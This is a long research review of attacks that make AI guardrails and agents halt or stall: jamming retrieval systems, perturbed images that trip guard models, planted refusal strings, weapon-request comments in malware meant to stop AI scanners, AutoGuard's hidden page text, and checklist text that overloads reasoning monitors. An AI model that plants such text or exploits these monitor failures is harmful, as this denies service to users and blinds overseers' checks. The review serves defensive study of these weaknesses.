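Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful requests accepted. One makes random changes to the request to try to disrupt the attacker's text. The other adds text that an optimiser has produced in advance to counteract the attacker's. The defences reduced the denial-of-service attack's success rate to about 40 per cent, but they also badly weakened the guardrail, which then caught fewer than 30 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless ones when nobody was attacking.

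The researchers also recommend simpler measures, advising users to protect their software, be careful about templates from strangers, and check what is actually being sent to the model if many requests fail. Once someone finds the inserted text, deleting it ends the attack.

### From the template to content that an agent reads

All the prompt-injection results require the attacker to have write access to the victim's template. To show that such access is realistic, Zhang and colleagues examined AnythingLLM, a program for building language-model applications. It keeps its templates in files that users can edit, and a public database listed 46 vulnerabilities in the program, most involving improper access to files. With the attacker's text in the template and Llama Guard 3 on the server, almost every request failed.

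The attacker must be able to rewrite files on someone's computer, which excludes most outsiders, who can at best get an agent to read a web page or a file. An attacker who can rewrite files could also crash the program, but the researchers argue that unexplained rejections are stealthier.

Zhang and colleagues mention, but do not test, an agent that appends a file's contents to its request, which would let an attacker who controls the file insert the text. Their other results suggest that the attack would be weaker in this case. The attacker does not know where the file's contents will end up in the request, so the success rates for text inserted at random positions are a better guide than those for text added at the end. Success also fell as prompts grew, and the surrounding material may be much longer than the study's longest prompts, which had about 3,000 characters. However, the attacker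 could put far more than 30 characters in a file.

The most important factor is whether the guardrail receives the file. Claude Code, for example, leaves tool results out of the requests it sends to its classifier.

### Documents that jam a retrieval system

Experiments on retrieval-augmented generation are a closer test of untrusted content. In this design, software searches a database for the documents most similar to a user's question, and a language model answers from them. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, found that a single planted document can stop such a system from answering a particular question, an attack they call jamming. A business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries.

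The attacker can add one document and edit it repeatedly, but cannot see or change the other documents and does not know which language model answers the questions. The attacker does know the exact wording of the target question and copies it at the start of the planted document. As a result, the search returned the document for that question more than 97 per cent of the time, and never for a different question.

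The rest of the document consists of 50 tokens. A program changes one token at a time and keeps whichever version brings the system's reply closest to a chosen refusal, such as a statement that answering might encourage harm. The search took 160 rounds on average, with 32 new candidates in each, or roughly 5,000 queries to the target system. An operator who monitored queries would have a good chance of noticing them.

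The search normally returned five documents, so at least four were genuine. Jamming still blocked between 28 and 73 per cent of the questions that the system had answered before the attack, depending on the model, the database and the refusal that the attacker aimed for. A plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse often worked better, blocking 90 per cent of questions in some settings. However, this method works only if the model follows instructions in retrieved text, and developers increasingly train models not to do so.

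In these figures, Shafran and colleagues counted any reply that failed to answer the question, not only false safety alarms. A reply of "I don't know" counted, and the program stopped as soon as those words appeared, so some of the planted documents may have merely confused the model.

The researchers also suggest that models with better safety scores are easier to jam. Llama-2-7B was the most vulnerable of the three models they compared on this point, and it ranked highest for trustworthiness on one benchmark. A model that refuses more readily is plausibly easier to jam, but three models are too few to establish the pattern. Shafran and colleagues found no correlation between vulnerability to jamming and scores on other safety benchmarks.

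Documents that the attacker optimised for one small model blocked at most 19 per cent of questions on another, and at most 13 per cent on eight larger models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Optimising the documents directly against three commercial models worked somewhat better and blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The optimised text is also easy to detect, because it is gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, averaged 291 for the planted documents and 16 for genuine ones, so a filter could separate them almost perfectly. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced jamming to 16 per cent or less. When there was no attack, between 5 and 14 per cent of reworded questions went unanswered even though the original wording had received an answer, while some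 other questions were answered only after rewording.

Two training methods that teach models to ignore instructions in retrieved text had opposite effects. With SecAlign, the optimised documents jammed between 5 and 20 per cent of questions. The documents usually worked better against StruQ than against the undefended model, and in one setting the share of questions jammed rose from 25 to 65 per cent. StruQ was much better at stopping planted instructions, so a defence against one way of causing refusals can increase exposure to another. Each rate comes from only 20 questions.

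### Readable documents that work across models

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids both the gibberish and the poor transfer. The planted documents are readable and contain no instructions. The attacker uses a language model to invent circumstances in which answering the question would seem risky. For a question about someone's identity, for example, the document might resemble a court record that forbids disclosing it. The answering model then refuses because of its own safety criteria.

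Different developers train their models to avoid many of the same risks, such as physical harm, social bias and breaches of legal or compliance rules. Li and colleagues reasoned that a document that makes one model refuse should therefore make others refuse too. In their setup, the attacker refines each document on a private test system and plants it without querying the target.

They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and reran earlier attacks on them with and without a prompt-injection filter. On one set of questions, Shafran and colleagues' jamming method succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time on Llama-3-8B but only 21.5 per cent on GPT-5.2. The filter reduced both rates to below 6 per cent. The new method had the highest success rates after filtering, a relative gain of 67.3 per cent over the average of the best earlier attack in each setting.

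Another earlier method plants an explicit request for dangerous information. It succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time on Llama-3-8B and 5.6 per cent on GPT-5.2, and never on GPT-5.2 after filtering. In Cohen's malware test, by contrast, text about weapons stopped Claude in every configuration. Li and colleagues were testing whether the answering model would refuse, while Cohen attributes his result to a separate safety layer. Newer models may have improved more than the safety layers around them at recognising that alarming text in a document is not the user's request.

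In Zhou and colleagues' attack, which aims to slow a guardrail down, readable text developed on one open model also worked on eight others.

Both jamming methods need a separate document for each question, or at least for each one the attacker can predict. An attacker can therefore use them to suppress a topic but not to bring down a whole service. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether one document could block a class of questions.

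### Pictures that trigger a separate guard model

The retrieval experiments mainly test whether the answering model refuses. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead attacked separate guard models, using pictures that users supply. Their attacker slightly alters ordinary photographs and posts them online. When someone later includes one in a request to an image editor or chatbot, the guard model blocks the request. The attacker needs no access to the user's software and does not know what the user will ask for.

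A guard model converts each picture into a list of numbers that represents its content, and forbidden pictures tend to have similar representations. Earlier attacks altered a photograph until its representation resembled that of one forbidden picture, or tuned the photograph to a fixed list of questions. Shi and colleagues make the representation resemble those of many forbidden pictures at once, so that the alarm depends less on the accompanying request. The attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time with one reference picture and 82 per cent of the time with 50.

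The tests covered four guard models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. When the altered photographs were paired with realistic requests, the attack succeeded 75.6 to 85.9 per cent of the time, while the original photographs triggered alarms at most 0.4 per cent of the time. The attacker could also get harmless pictures flagged specifically for violence or sexual content about as reliably. If a service suspends accounts for serious violations, a false flag of that kind could get a user suspended as well as blocking the request.

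The attack requires the guard model's parameters, and images made for one guard model triggered another only 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of the time. This low transfer rate is a reason to have several different monitors vote on whether to halt. Shi and colleagues point out that poor transfer may suit an attacker who runs a competing service, because the images would not affect the attacker's own guard model.

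Routine image processing gave only partial protection. In a test with smaller alterations, compressing the images lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4 to 71.2 per cent, and the most effective form of smoothing lowered it to 61.4 per cent.

### Newer text guardrails

Tests of the text guardrails of 2025 and 2026 mostly use fixed sets of harmless prompts that no attacker has adapted to the model. The prompts in one such set, NotInject, contain words that are common in prompt-injection attacks. *CAPTURE* (2025) attributes false positives to guardrails' reliance on keywords, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that particular words strongly affect the verdict.

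*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) breaks down the errors on NotInject by the number of these trigger words in each prompt. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6 per cent of those with three. The rate rose from 0 to 3.5 per cent for Qwen3Guard and from 0.9 to 2.7 per cent for WildGuard, though these increases represent only a few prompts. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard, the study's own model, made no errors.

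*PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites a warning from NotInject's creators that their test set may understate false positives on realistic text. It also reports finding no published method that eliminates false positives on harmless security-related prompts from public sources.

A guardrail that rarely blocks harmless prompts in ordinary tests can still be easy to trigger deliberately. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the Llama Guard models blocked almost no harmless prompts and missed between 78 and 96 per cent of harmful ones. Yet Zhang and colleagues needed only a few dozen characters to make models from the same family reject nearly every harmless request. Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 9 per cent of harmless prompts and missed 18 per cent of harmful ones in the same tests, but those rates are equally poor evidence of how it would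 handle text optimised against it.

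## Halts triggered on purpose in real cases

Outside research, people trying to stop an AI system have planted a test string that Anthropic had published or pasted an openly forbidden request into a file, neither of which requires optimised text. Several people have shown in their own trials that these methods can work, but there is much less evidence of real damage. One account describes half a day lost to the test string. Security companies have found forbidden text in real malware, but have not named a scanner in everyday use that let a file through because of it.

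### A test string that anyone could plant

By September 2025, Anthropic had put the test string in its documentation so that developers could trigger a refusal without writing a prompt that broke the rules. Frichette credits Austin Parker with the original research on planting the string in other people's text, and Lizzie Moratti with sharing a second test string, which was much less reliable in Frichette's tests. In January 2026 Moratti, posting as morattisec, reported that Claude seemed to stop when given a link to the documentation page and asked what it was. Moratti expected attackers to put the string in malicious programs to prevent analysis, or to use it to break tools that collect web pages and send them to Claude. Frichette now cites a report on "vibe reversing" malware as a real use of the technique, but does not say whether it stopped anyone's analysis.

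The string was useful to attackers mainly because it was predictable. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik writes that safety keywords can also cause refusals, but their effect depends on the context and the developer's policy. An attacker using the string did not have to search for wording that worked. Frichette notes that because the string was specific to Claude, it could also reveal which company's model a service was using.

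Aphyr found that Claude stopped only when a page formatted the string as code, and ignored it in page headers and ordinary paragraphs. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so a newly planted string could take days to work.

clawtom compares the string to EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design. EICAR lets people check that their antivirus software is working without handling real malware, and Anthropic's string let developers check their refusal handling in much the same way. But as clawtom acknowledges, people run EICAR on their own systems, while an attacker plants the refusal string in someone else's path. The consequences also differ. Antivirus software typically isolates the one file that contains the test pattern, whereas the refusal string could end a whole session.

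### Twelve hours of debugging

The only detailed account of an outage is a self-report by clawtom, an affected agent built on Claude, about a string planted on a Wikipedia discussion page. The person who planted the string left a comment saying it was time to test Claude's kill switch, so the halt was clearly deliberate. Anyone with a Wikipedia account could have planted the string.

The first clue was a series of usage-policy violations in the logs, which made it look as if the agent was doing something forbidden when it was only reading a page. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task did not help, probably because the string was still in the context saved from earlier runs. The agent's operator, Bryan, eventually fixed the problem by clearing that context and changing the code to replace the string before it reached the model.

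clawtom also submitted a filter to NanoClaw, the software that runs the agent, to remove the string from web pages and search results by default. A coding session published on Traces mentions similar code in Clawdbot, another personal assistant. Filtering is easy when the trigger is one fixed string, but it would be much harder to filter out every way of asking for help with a weapon.

### Refusals that persist in stored history

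Anthropic's 2025 documentation told developers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, because a trigger left in stored history keeps causing refusals. The current version of the page, *Handle streaming refusals*, still tells them to reset the conversation.

Users have run into the same problem without any attacker. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code had begun blocking security researchers' work that it had accepted a few days earlier. Once a conversation contained something the system flagged, even a follow-up message could fail, and researchers had to start over. Some of them were developing exploits, so Anthropic may have intended the first refusal, but later refusals also blocked harmless messages.

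An independent help page by yurukusa, *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, describes a wave of false positives in June. Ordinary code edits or a simple status command could trigger the block, and after that even a greeting failed. Rewording the message did not help.

In these cases the refusals persisted without the test string. Any planted text that triggers the same classifiers could presumably block a conversation until someone removes the text. Applications where several people share one conversation history are especially exposed, because one participant's message can stop replies to everyone.

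Anthropic had patched the string's behaviour by May 2026, about eight months after the string became public. The string was also missing from the 13 May version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation. The patch removed a free, reliable trigger, but applications still have to clear their history after a refusal.

### Forbidden text in the Hades packages

In June 2026, several security companies analysed Hades, a wave of the Shai-Hulud campaign that targeted PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The attackers published malicious versions of genuine bioinformatics tools and packages with names similar to those of popular software. The malware stole passwords, access keys and other credentials from developers' machines. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 60 malicious package files on PyPI, including 37 from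 the first weekend.

The credential stealer was a JavaScript file that began with a long comment about weapons, like the sample Cohen tested. Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, found that the comment filled the first 99 lines and all the executable code was on line 101. The comment contained a statement that the model's safety rules no longer applied and a request for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. A scanner that sends the beginning of the file to a model therefore sends the forbidden request before any malicious code.

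Researchers describe the purpose of the text differently. Socket thinks the attackers wanted to make the model refuse or confuse it before it reached the malware. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* quotes another company, StepSecurity, which describes text that tells the model to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Zscaler lists two variants of the file. The difference matters here because a refusal leaves the package without a verdict and counts as a halt, whereas a false "clean" verdict is an ordinary false negative.

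The evidence that the text stopped a scanner is weak. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, says that the refusals cause AI scanners to skip the file entirely, but gives no test result. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions a user of the social network X who gave the file to Anthropic's Fable model and got a "Chat paused" message, which the article calls "by no means scientific". Cohen's comparison of several models is better evidence that such text can cause refusals, but he too was running a trial, and he did not find a company whose defences had failed.

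Some evidence also suggests that the text did not prevent detection. Socket's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades* reports that the company's AI malware detection system identified the first wave of packages. Those packages included the JavaScript file, but the system may have reacted to another part of them, such as the code that ran whenever Python started. Socket also reports that its AI scanner flagged a later package, langchain-core-mcp. That package did not contain the file with the weapons text, so its detection does not show whether the scanner could handle the text.

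Raj's company, Endor Labs, reported the six bioinformatics packages he analysed, and PyPI quarantined them between 3 and 23 minutes after publication. The text did not keep these packages available for long, whatever effect it had on AI scanners.

### Which conventional checks still worked

Besides pattern-matching and behavioural rules, Socket lists other checks that the weapons text does not defeat. A parser, which analyses a program's structure, can separate comments from code, and tests for unusually random data can find encrypted or scrambled sections. Nothing in these checks would make them stop at a request for weapon designs.

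Raj also points to warning signs outside the file. The attackers had uploaded Python packages with a JavaScript tool, which is unusual, and the new versions had no matching releases in the projects' public code. An automated check can detect both without using a language model.

However, the weapons text was only one of the attackers' precautions, and the others were aimed at defences that do not use language models. In some packages, they put the malware's trigger in compiled code, where someone reading only the Python source would not find it. The langchain-core-mcp package contained a loader that searched the computer for the JavaScript file instead of carrying its own copy, so a scanner that expected both parts in one package could miss it.

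### GuardBreaker

In August 2026, the security company ESET described the same kind of trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine and named it GuardBreaker. The attackers used a script that installed MATCHBOIL, a program for delivering further malware. They had added a comment to the script that asked for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and says that only this group uses MATCHBOIL. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, UAC-0099 typically targets the transport and energy sectors and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

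ESET infers the attackers' aim from the comment, which has no function in the script. The inference is reasonable, especially since in other recent attacks UAC-0099 had checked for IDA and Wireshark, programs that analysts use to study software and network traffic. But ESET does not say that the comment stopped a scanner, or even that the target used an AI scanner.

Such a short request probably would not stop many current models. In Li and colleagues' retrieval experiments, planted requests for dangerous information rarely made GPT-5.2 refuse. A separate safety layer like the one in Cohen's test might be easier to trigger. The attackers had little reason not to try, because the comment takes a few seconds to add and does not interfere with the malware. The comment could give the script away, though, because mentions of nuclear weapons are easy to search for and unusual in ordinary installation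 scripts.

ESET recommends several layers of detection, so that one language model's output is never enough to clear a file. Its vice-president for AI, Juraj Janosik, told Help Net Security that some conventional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. He mentions behavioural analysis, reputation systems and sandboxing (running a suspicious program in isolation to see what it does). Ukraine's national cyber-response team, CERT-UA, had documented the infection chain in July.

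### When a refusal counts as a pass

Cohen's worry about scanners that treat a refusal as "nothing found" applies to software that blocks a package only after a "malicious" verdict. If the software releases a package only after a "clean" verdict, a refusal keeps the malware out.

Zscaler advises companies to escalate, and never clear, any file that a scanner refuses to analyse. Olejnik recommends recording the result as "assessment incomplete" and retrying with another method, such as a filter that does not use a language model. ESET also says missing output should lead to further checks.

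A developer can easily make a scanner fail open by accident. Anthropic warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response with a refusal code inside it, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. In a batch of requests, Anthropic's system labels a refused request "succeeded".

Olejnik describes a more serious version in systems where the model decides which tools to run next. If the model refuses at the start, those tools never run and the system collects no evidence, yet the record can look as if the run finished normally. A refusal can therefore also disable conventional checks, so the ones Socket lists are a reliable backup only if they run independently of the model.

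Treating refusals as failed checks stops the trick from getting malware through, but an attacker who managed to add similar text to a harmless package could get that package held back, denying service to its users. Neither Socket nor ESET reports such an attack. The risk is probably worth accepting for a malware scanner, since a person can release a blocked package but cannot undo the theft of a company's credentials.

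### Site owners who turn Claude away

Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, added Anthropic's test string to every page of a blog. In the published demonstration, a chat with Claude about one of the pages paused with a message about safety filters. Another site owner, cerement, posted the string and suggested adding it to CLAUDE.md to keep Claude away from a code repository.

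The string could end a user's whole conversation with Claude, including any unrelated work in it, whereas an ordinary block only denies a visitor access to the site. Someone who had asked Claude an innocent question about the blog therefore suffered an induced halt, even if the owner's reasons were understandable.

It is also unclear whether this protected anyone from spam. The string worked only if the spammer's software used Claude to read the page. Aphyr showed that Claude stopped, but gave no figures for spam before and after. One of the blog's readers worried that publicity would lead someone to release a tool that removed the string. Another expected Anthropic to change the behaviour, which it later did.

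### AutoGuard

Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, tried to get a similar effect with ordinary language. Their system, AutoGuard, adds text to a web page that agents read but human visitors cannot see. The text is meant to make the agent's model treat its current task as a violation of its safety rules. The intended targets are doing something harmful, so stopping them is not an induced halt in the sense used here. But the text can also affect harmless agents, and Lee and Park measured how much.

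AutoGuard uses a language model to write many candidate texts, each tailored to a particular agent model and one of ten kinds of jailbreak. A second language model judges whether the agent refused. Successful texts go into a library, and the first model revises the rest.

The next stage looks for one text that works against as many combinations as possible. It uses a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and gradually favours those that do well, while still trying the others. In each of 500 rounds, AutoGuard picks a text and tests it ten times, once for each kind of jailbreak and twice for each of five agent models. The score for the round is the average over the ten tests of

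*s*(1 + α*D*ₘ + β*D*ₐ).

Here *s* is 1 if the agent refuses and 0 otherwise. *D*ₘ is the share of earlier tests in which that agent model did not refuse, and *D*ₐ is the same share for that kind of jailbreak. The constants α and β set how much extra credit a text gets for stopping the harder cases. Lee and Park then use the text with the highest average score.

They tested it on agents with three harmful tasks: collecting personal data from a university website, writing divisive comments on a news site, and looking for security weaknesses in a website. The table gives the overall results. Its two columns do not add up to 100 per cent because a task could also fail without an explicit refusal.

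| Text added to the page | Harmful task succeeded | Agent explicitly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.2% |
| Fake system message telling the agent to refuse | 73.2% | 20.9% |
| Legal or regulatory warning | 71.1% | 22.3% |
| AutoGuard | 9.1% | 80.9% |

Refusal rates understate AutoGuard's effect on some models. With AutoGuard, GPT-5.1 explicitly refused only 37 per cent of the requests to look for security weaknesses, but none of its attempts succeeded, while 46 per cent succeeded without it. The model often discussed security in general terms instead of carrying out the task.

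AutoGuard had probably used five of the six models in the main test to choose the text, so the results are limited evidence that it would work on unfamiliar models. The sixth was a version of Llama 3.3 modified to suppress refusals. AutoGuard reduced this model's success rate to zero on two tasks, and from 86 to 23 per cent on the divisive comments. Lee and Park conclude that the text relies partly on safety training and also works as an instruction that the model follows. If so, AutoGuard is partly an ordinary prompt injection, and it may become less effective as developers train models to ignore instructions in web pages.

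In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the position of the text strongly affected the success rate against some guard models. AutoGuard worked about equally well at the beginning, middle and end of a page. It also worked on the more complicated pages of three real university departments and three news organisations, where GPT-4o refused about 97 per cent of the data-collection requests and 98 per cent of the requests for divisive comments. Lee and Park inserted the text as the agent read each page, without altering the live websites.

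For agents that also look at pages as images, the researchers made the text visible. In a test with the commercial agent framework Browser Use and GPT-5.1, the success rate fell from 94 per cent to zero for data collection, but only from 88 to 48 per cent for divisive comments.

### What AutoGuard does to harmless agents

Lee and Park also added the text to websites in WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks. GPT-4o completed 4.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with an official baseline of 13.1 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, the text cut the agent's successes by about two-thirds, although the agent was doing nothing harmful. The baseline was a published figure, so part of the gap may come from differences in the test setup. Because the baseline success rate was so low, the result is only a rough guide to the effect on more capable agents.

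The researchers then had a language model reword the text so that it would not interfere with harmless agents. The rewording removed any significant loss on WebArena, but the refusal rate for harmful tasks fell by more than 10 per cent on GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lee and Park prefer the stronger version and suggest using it only on sensitive pages, such as member directories and administration panels. Someone who wanted to disrupt other people's agents would have no reason to limit it to those pages.

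The main results assume that the attacker does not know about the hidden text. An attacker who does know can have a second language model remove suspicious passages from each page before the agent reads it. Doing so restored the success rate to 79 per cent for data collection and 84 per cent for divisive comments, but made processing each page about three times slower and 32 per cent more expensive. Lee and Park argue that the delay and expense would discourage large-scale attacks, but paying 32 per cent more seems unlikely to deter someone who expects to profit from the data.

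To defeat the filter, the researchers disguised the page's genuine content as malicious code, while a script displayed it normally to human visitors. The filter then deleted the information the attacker wanted, and the success rate for data collection fell to 8 per cent. Agents still wrote divisive comments 97 per cent of the time, but the filter had removed the news article, so the comments were generic and unrelated to it.

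In that last experiment, the site owner deliberately caused false positives in the attacker's own filter. The same method would work against a legitimate company that filters web pages to protect its agents. A hostile website could make the filter delete harmless information that an agent needs, and the agent might then fail at its task without receiving a refusal or an error.

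## Overloading the monitor so that no verdict arrives

An attacker can stop an agent that waits for a verdict before each action by keeping the guardrail busy, without causing a false alarm. Guardrails that write out their reasoning are the most vulnerable, because a longer analysis delays the verdict. A keyword filter, or a classifier that outputs a single score, has no written analysis for an attacker to prolong.

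Zhou and colleagues point to three features that make reasoning guardrails a good target. The guardrail runs before every action, so a delay can recur at each step. It reads untrusted content. Its developers want it to examine suspicious material thoroughly, so an attacker can give it more work by supplying more to examine.

### Content shaped like the guardrail's checklist

Earlier attacks slowed language models by giving them unrelated work, such as a long logic puzzle hidden in a document. A chat model may try to solve the puzzle, but a guardrail usually doesn't, because it is prompted to judge an action and the puzzle is just part of the material it reviews.

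Zhou and colleagues planted text that resembled the guardrail's own instructions. Many guardrails follow a template in which they list categories of risk, assess each one, weigh the evidence and give a verdict. The planted text sets out a longer version of this template, which the guardrail tends to follow as if it were part of its task. In one example, about 800 characters of planted text led to more than 50,000 characters of analysis.

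Measurements inside the model fit this explanation. During these long analyses, the model attended 9.6 times as strongly as usual to the headings it had already written (attention is how a model draws on earlier text). Its uncertainty about the next token fell by half, from 0.264 to 0.132 bits. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model is mechanically filling in a form, with each heading leading it to write more headings.

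An automated search against TS-Guard-8B, an open guardrail model, found the text. In each round, another language model read the most successful texts so far, along with the guardrail's full responses, and wrote five variants of each. The search scored every variant by the average length of the guardrail's reasoning across several situations, then kept the best five that were not near-copies of each other. The best text made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce about 59,000 characters of reasoning, compared with only 7,000 when the search kept a single candidate per round. Another version of the search used less compute by rearranging the text with fixed rules instead of having a language model write it.

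The researchers then gave the finished text, unchanged, to other models acting as guardrails. They report transfer to eight further models, but their results list only seven besides TS-Guard-8B. Across three sets of agent tasks, the guardrails' reasoning was 13 to 63 times as long as for harmless text of similar length. The peak was 63.4 times for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27.7 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 24.4 for GPT-4o mini and 23.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. Zhou and colleagues call these token figures, although they counted characters.

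Six earlier methods of slowing language models lengthened the reasoning by a factor of only 1.11 to 1.20. The comparison used only Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the gap is so wide that the choice of model is unlikely to explain it.

It is less certain how well the attack would work on the guardrails companies use now. The Claude and GPT models in the test date from 2024, and the researchers made most of the models act as guardrails by giving them a published safety template. The exact template seems to matter little, since the reasoning length stayed within about 20 per cent of the original when they tried the text with two other templates on three of the models.

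### Slowdowns in four agent systems

Zhou and colleagues also attacked four working agent systems. They list peak increases of 36, 148, 131 and 18 times together as delays, but the first and last are increases in token count.

| System | Typical increase | Peak increase | What the peak covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (writes software) | 25.9× tokens, text in the README | 36.3× tokens | One task |
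| LangGraph (several agents working together) | 10.3× delay, text in tool results | 148.2× delay | One check |
| BrowserGym (uses websites) | 27.6× delay | 131× delay | One checkout task of 15 steps |
| OSWorld (uses a desktop computer) | – | 18.4× tokens, 14.4× delay | One action, with generation forced to continue |

In OpenHands, the agent's own model rates the risk of each action as it proposes it, without a separate guardrail model. Because that model also has to complete the user's task, it was less likely to fill in a long checklist. The researchers instead planted contradictory information about how risky an action was. This text worked best in the README, a software project's introductory file, which agents tend to read early and keep in their history. The text also made the model rate some legitimate actions as medium or high risk, so a single file could cause both delays and false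 alarms. The file stays in the project, where it can later affect other developers' agents.

The paper reports that checking one OpenHands task takes over 59 minutes, up from 138 seconds. The 138 seconds matches 15 actions at 9.2 seconds each, and the 59 minutes matches that total multiplied by the average increase in tokens. The figures therefore seem to be estimates that assume delay grows in proportion to tokens, rather than timings of an actual task. The paper also gives the results for each file type as fractions of three tasks, although its text describes 20.

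In the BrowserGym test, the researchers built a small online shop and hid the text in a part of the page that people cannot see but the guardrail reads. The average time per check rose from 1.3 to 35.3 seconds. On the checkout task, the guardrail's checks took almost 22 minutes in total over 15 steps, or about 87 seconds per step.

The LangGraph peak comes from a single check that took 730.8 seconds instead of the usual five or so. Averages were much lower and varied by subject. Healthcare tasks used 12.3 times as many tokens as usual, while legal tasks used only 1.3 times as many. The attack is also harder here because each agent rewrites material before passing it on. The agents removed security terms and instructions about how to reason, but kept tables, section headings and specific facts such as dates. In one case the rewriting helped the attack, when an agent turned the planted content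 into tables and the guardrail's reasoning grew from 135 to 20,425 characters.

The OSWorld result is the weakest evidence for the attack. Its guardrail, ShieldAgent, runs three checks per action and was trained to write only about 170 tokens for each. To lengthen the output, the researchers forced the model to continue past where it would have stopped. An outsider who can only plant text cannot do that, and the paper's threat model rules it out. The result better supports the claim that training a guardrail to answer briefly protects it.

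### How one document delays other agents

A small example shows how much one long check can cost the other agents that share a guardrail.

Suppose ten agents share a guardrail that checks one action at a time, in order of arrival. A normal check takes 2 seconds, and each agent works for 28 seconds between checks. If the requests arrive 3 seconds apart, nobody waits, and the guardrail is busy two-thirds of the time. Then one agent reads a planted document, and its next check takes 60 seconds, 30 times as long as usual. The other nine agents send their requests 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 27 seconds after the slow check begins. The *k*th of these agents waits

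60 + 2(*k* − 1) − 3*k* = 58 − *k* seconds.

The waits range from 49 to 57 seconds and average 53. One slow check has made the other nine agents wait for a combined total of almost eight minutes.

If the document stays in the first agent's history, all of that agent's later checks may take 60 seconds too. For each action, every other agent then spends 28 seconds working, 58 seconds waiting and 2 seconds being checked. That is one action every 88 seconds instead of every 30, so their throughput falls by about two-thirds, although none of them has read the document. A second copy of the guardrail would remove the waiting, but only until a second agent read the document and the two slow checks overlapped.

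Zhou and colleagues measured a smaller loss in LangGraph, with four worker agents taking turns to use one guardrail. One worker with poisoned content reduced the group's throughput by 23.3 per cent, and the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds. This slowdown is serious but falls well short of the paper's claim that the attack can paralyse the whole system.

Separate guardrails do not fully contain the problem if agents pass the document to one another. When one agent sent the document to three specialist agents, the guardrail had to analyse it three times. In a four-stage pipeline, the delays at each stage added up, and a block at any stage ended the work.

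NeMo Guardrails, the NVIDIA software in the LangGraph test, can hide some ordinary delays. According to NVIDIA's *runtime security faq*, it normally checks a prompt before calling the main model, but it can also run the check while the model writes its reply and discard the reply if necessary. This works when the check takes about as long as writing the reply. It would save little time on a check that takes 12 minutes, and it would not help with the output checks that Zhou and colleagues attacked, because those start after the reply is written.

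### Filters and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues considered three defences: filtering the input, using a more capable guardrail and limiting how long the guardrail may reason.

The researchers used a classifier trained to detect prompt injection as the filter. It scored typical injections at 1.0 and the planted checklists below 0.001. They argue that perplexity filters, which would catch the gibberish in Shafran and colleagues' jamming documents, would miss this text because it reads fluently. However, they tested only one filter, and its developers had not trained it on this attack. A filter trained to recognise planted checklists might do better, but it could also flag genuine security policies, which often look much the same.

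The researchers also claim that more capable models reason for even longer because they follow the planted template more faithfully. The evidence for this is thin, since they report no test comparing weaker and stronger versions of the same model, and some of their other results suggest the opposite. When they moved the BrowserGym text between models, the delay grew 27.6 times on GPT-4o mini but only 6.9 times on DeepSeek-R1, a model built for extended reasoning. Part of the difference may be that reasoning models already write a lot, which makes a large ratio harder to reach. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, produced the longest analysis in the main test. It ran to more than 520,000 characters, but this was only 26 times the model's usual length.

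Another possible defence is to use a second monitor to check the guardrail for signs of a loop. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) tested such a monitor on ordinary reasoning models. In one case, an attack increased a model's output 33.9 times, and the monitor reduced it to 0.11 times the normal amount. With so little output, the model may well have stopped before reaching an answer. Stopping early saves computing power, but a guardrail that stops before reaching an answer still hasn't given a verdict.

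### Why a time limit forces a choice

An operator can limit how many tokens or seconds a guardrail may spend on each check. If the guardrail reaches the limit before it returns a verdict, the system must either allow the action unchecked or block it. Zhou and colleagues tested both options in the online shop, with a limit of 30 seconds.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Delay per step | Guardrail tokens per task |
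|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s | 793 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s | 31,203 |
| Attack, allow at the limit | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s | 2,409 |
| Attack, block at the limit | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s | 5,644 |

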